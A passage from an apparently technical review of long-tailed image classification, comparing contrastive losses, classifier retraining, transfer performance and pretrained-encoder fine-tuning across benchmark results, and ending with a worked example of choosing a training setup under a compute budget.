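| FBCL | 56.6 ± 0.1 | 37.5 ± 0.4 | 72.2 ± 0.1 | 71.9 ± 0.3 |

On ImageNet-LT, the best and worst methods differ by 1.4 points. InfoNCE does as well as SupCon and BCL on the few-shot group. That makes sense for SupCon, which almost always reduces to InfoNCE for the rarest classes.

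As with the few-group scores, BCL's overall lead over SupCon is within the variation between runs, while FBCL's lead over BCL is probably real. FBCL's lead is 0.6 points, or about 300 more correct answers on 50,000 test images.

The differences on iNaturalist are larger but less certain. FBCL leads BCL by 0.9 points, about 2.6 standard errors, which is only suggestive with three runs each. Switching from InfoNCE to FBCL raises accuracy by 2.3 points in the many group and 2.0 in the few group, so the benefit on iNaturalist isn't specific to rare classes.

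### Gains on top of other methods

Jeong and colleagues also averaged the anchors by class in two stronger methods. With ProCo, accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose from 57.1 ± 0.2 to 57.4 ± 0.1 overall and from 38.1 ± 0.4 to 38.8 ± 0.2 on the few group. On iNaturalist, it rose from 72.3 ± 0.2 to 72.7 ± 0.5. These gains are about half as large as those over BCL, and none would be convincing alone.

The other method combines BCL with DBM, which adjusts the classifier's margins. Balancing the anchors raised its accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 56.5% to 56.9% overall, and from 41.4% to 42.3% on the few-shot group. Accuracy improved in all six comparisons, which covered BCL, ProCo and DBM on two datasets each, and a small real effect explains that better than luck does.

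DBM itself had a much larger effect on rare classes. Adding it to BCL raised the few group from 36.2% to 41.4%, about four times the gain from balancing the anchors, and lowered the many group from 65.8% to 64.4%.

### Transfer to other datasets

An encoder may be useful for tasks other than the one it was trained on. The table shows the average accuracy of a wider range of encoders when Jeong and colleagues tested how well they transfer to 11 other image datasets. GPaCo is a later version of PaCo.

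| Training on ImageNet-LT | Linear classifier | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 64.2 | 76.3 |
| PaCo | 64.6 | 82.7 |
| GPaCo | 66.3 | 84.3 |
| Logit-adjusted classifier with InfoNCE | 68.5 | 83.5 |
| Logit-adjusted classifier with SupCon | 68.6 | 83.5 |
| Logit-adjusted classifier with BCL | 68.7 | 83.8 |
| Logit-adjusted classifier with FBCL | 69.1 | 84.5 |

All four two-branch encoders beat plain cross-entropy by at least 4 points on frozen features and at least 7 after fine-tuning. The choice of contrastive term changed the result by at most 1 point. But the cross-entropy encoder came from a different training set-up, so the contrastive branch may not account for all of the gain.

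FBCL beat BCL on 9 of the 11 datasets with a linear classifier and on 10 with fine-tuning. The average fine-tuning gain was 0.7 points, but almost half of it came from MIT67, a set of indoor scenes with only 1,340 test images. The table has no standard deviations. If each row comes from one trained encoder, agreement across datasets doesn't show that another training run would give the same ranking.

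Accuracy on ImageNet-LT predicts these results poorly. GPaCo reached 52.6% there after 90 epochs, 4 points below FBCL, but the two were almost equal after fine-tuning. Someone who wants an encoder for later tasks should therefore test it on such tasks.

### Retraining only the classifier

The alternative that takes the least compute leaves out the contrastive loss. Terven and colleagues train an encoder and classifier for 200 epochs with balanced softmax. They then freeze the encoder and train the classifier for another 40 epochs on batches sampled equally from all classes. On ImageNet-LT, this second stage takes less than a tenth as long as the first.

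| Dataset | Stage | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Before retraining | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 ± 0.6 |
| ImageNet-LT | After retraining | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 ± 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, factor 100 | Before retraining | 61.9 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 40.7 ± 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, factor 100 | After retraining | 57.2 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 41.1 ± 1.0 |

A higher few-group score does not prove that the features improved. On ImageNet-LT, the few group gained 6.9 points without any change to the encoder, while the many group lost 9.1 points and overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

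The second stage probably corrects for class frequency twice. As before, the training loss adds $\log \pi_y$, the logarithm of the class's share of the training data, to each raw score $s_y$. Let $p(x \mid y)$ be the probability of image $x$ within class $y$. In the first stage, classes appear at their natural frequencies, so the best scores satisfy

$$s_y + \log \pi_y = \log p(x \mid y) + \log \pi_y + \text{constant}$$

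The two frequency terms cancel, and the raw scores favour no class. In the second stage, all classes appear equally often, so $\log \pi_y$ disappears from the right-hand side and

$$s_y = \log p(x \mid y) - \log \pi_y + \text{constant}$$

At the optimum, the smallest ImageNet-LT class would have an advantage of $\log 256 \approx 5.5$ over the largest. A frozen encoder and a short schedule may keep the classifier from reaching this optimum, but the losses on the many group fit this explanation. Ordinary cross-entropy in the second stage would avoid the double correction, though Terven and colleagues did not test it.

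Their 45.1% is not comparable with FBCL's 37.5%, because their few group seems to include many classes that other researchers count as medium. They describe the usual groups, but weighting their first-stage scores by the usual group sizes gives an overall accuracy of 54.4%, not the reported 51.0%. A plain average of the three scores gives 51.05%, which suggests that each group holds about a third of the classes.

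The overall scores aren't comparable either. Terven and colleagues used a smaller batch and simpler augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) than Jeong and colleagues. These differences may explain why Terven and colleagues' classifier scored 51.0% after 200 epochs, while the two-branch models reached 55% or more after 90.

### What a contrastive term adds

*BCE3S* includes a contrastive loss term, although BCE stands for binary cross-entropy. This term scores each pair separately with a logistic function. It compares each image with one stored embedding per class, so every negative class counts once.

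Its ablation on CIFAR-100-LT, at an imbalance factor of 100, includes runs without that term. Adding the term raised overall accuracy from 53.9% to 56.0% and accuracy on the few group from 19.2% to 22.8%. With ordinary cross-entropy and a softmax contrastive loss, the contrastive term raised accuracy from 51.5% to 53.9%. Neither comparison has standard deviations. The method's headline score of 59.5% also includes other rebalancing techniques, which seem to add more than the contrastive term.

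On ImageNet-LT, the reported accuracy after 200 epochs is 57.85%, compared with 57.8% for ProCo in the same list. A lead of 0.05 points is too small to mean much. The group scores of 68.1%, 55.9% and 40.6% also average to 58.6% with the standard weights, so either the overall accuracy or at least one group score is slightly off.

Three ablations compare models with and without a contrastive term.

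| Experiment | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-100-LT | 50.8 | 52.4 with SupCon, 53.9 with BCL |
| *BCE3S*, CIFAR-100-LT | 53.9 | 56.0 |
| Ma and colleagues, ImageNet-LT | 60.4 | 60.4 with SupCon, 61.1 with their aligned loss |

The ImageNet-LT experiment shows the smallest gain and is the most demanding test, because the classifier-only baseline also trained on four views of each image. Going from one view to four had already raised the baseline's accuracy by about 5 points. In Zhu and colleagues' two-branch model, the contrastive branch adds two views, and part of its benefit may come from them. This would also explain why InfoNCE, SupCon and BCL give such similar results in the matched comparison.

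### Starting from a pretrained model

All the ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist scores above come from networks trained on the long-tailed data alone. Many practitioners now start from a large pretrained model, which already has features for rare classes. In 2024, Shi and colleagues reported that heavy fine-tuning of such models hurts tail classes and recommended changing only a small share of the weights. Jeong and colleagues say the effect of imbalanced data on fine-tuning is still not fully understood.

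On Places-LT, a long-tailed set of scene photographs, Ma and colleagues use an older setup, starting from a ResNet-152 pretrained on the full ImageNet. Their aligned loss reaches 42.4% accuracy, against published scores of 41.2% for PaCo and 38.6% for balanced softmax. Both contrastive methods score higher than balanced softmax, but these runs don't separate the effect of the contrastive term from the effects of the extra views and other changes.

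*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and better controlled test, in which models looked for man-made objects in sonar images of the seafloor. The encoder was DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on 1.7 billion web images. Of the 336,298 training images, 2,791 showed a target, a ratio of 119 to 1. The paper measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches its maximum of 1 when a model ranks every target above everything else.

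| Model | Area under the curve, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Frozen encoder with a linear classifier | 0.300 ± 0.011 |
| Small trainable additions to the frozen weights (LoRA) | 0.679 ± 0.027 |
| The same, then training on difficult negatives | 0.682 ± 0.007 |
| The same, then training with SupCon | 0.682 ± 0.016 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.698 ± 0.046 |

In runs with matched seeds, the SupCon stage changed the score by 0.0002 ± 0.0096. Removing the SupCon term from that stage lowered the score by 0.0041, and varying its weight from 0.1 to 10 changed it by at most 0.0074, both within the noise.

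Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the earlier stages had left little room for SupCon to improve the embeddings. The SupCon loss was about 5.34 for embeddings with no class structure and would be 4.28 for fully collapsed classes. It was already between 4.40 and 4.62 when the SupCon stage began, so supervised adaptation had achieved roughly 70% to 90% of the possible reduction.

The experiment is weaker evidence about long-tailed data than you would expect from the ratio of 119 to 1. The SupCon stage trained on all 2,791 targets but only 5,000 other images, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. With only two classes, no tail classes could merge either. SupCon might have more effect earlier in training, which the team plans to test.

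Contrastive training without labels did help in the same study. An encoder adapted with InfoNCE and a clustering loss scored 0.635 with a linear classifier, more than twice the score of the frozen original. Its training data included the unlabelled test images, which gave it an advantage. Fine-tuning all the weights worked about as well as LoRA, so the warning about heavy fine-tuning didn't apply here, although three seeds are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

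### A worked decision

Suppose a team has labels for 1,000 classes with the same class sizes as ImageNet-LT. The team's budget allows the encoder to process the training set 270 times for each final model.

The team should first try a pretrained model, if one exists for similar images. It can train a logit-adjusted classifier on the frozen features, then add a small set of trainable weights. This uses far less than the full budget. If the result clearly beats a short pilot run trained from scratch, the team can use the remaining budget to adapt the pretrained model, and testing a contrastive term is optional.

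If no pretrained model suits the images, the same budget can pay for any of these runs:

- a logit-adjusted classifier with one view per image, for 270 epochs;
- a logit-adjusted classifier with three views per image, for 90 epochs;
- a two-branch model with FBCL and three views per image, for 90 epochs.

The three-view classifier will probably be the hardest to beat, because extra views helped so much in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The team trains each option with three seeds and the same augmentation, then scores them on a balanced validation set.

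Suppose the three-view classifier averages 57.0% and FBCL 57.5% over three runs each, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for both. The difference of 0.5 points has a standard error of about 0.25, and two standard errors is too little to rely on with so few runs. Four more seeds per option would probably show whether FBCL is better, but that would take eight more full runs for a possible gain of half a point. Unless that gain would justify the extra runs, the team should keep the simpler three-view classifier.

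If FBCL instead averages 58.5%, the difference is six standard errors and the contrastive branch is worth using. The team should then check which groups improved, because a gain on the many group alone wouldn't justify the branch if the purpose is to find rare species.

Retraining the classifier comes last because it takes little compute and works with either encoder. The team can train it on class-balanced batches with ordinary cross-entropy and compare the group scores before and after. Before looking at the test set, the team should decide how many common-class errors it will accept for each rare-class error it avoids, based on the consequences of those errors in use.
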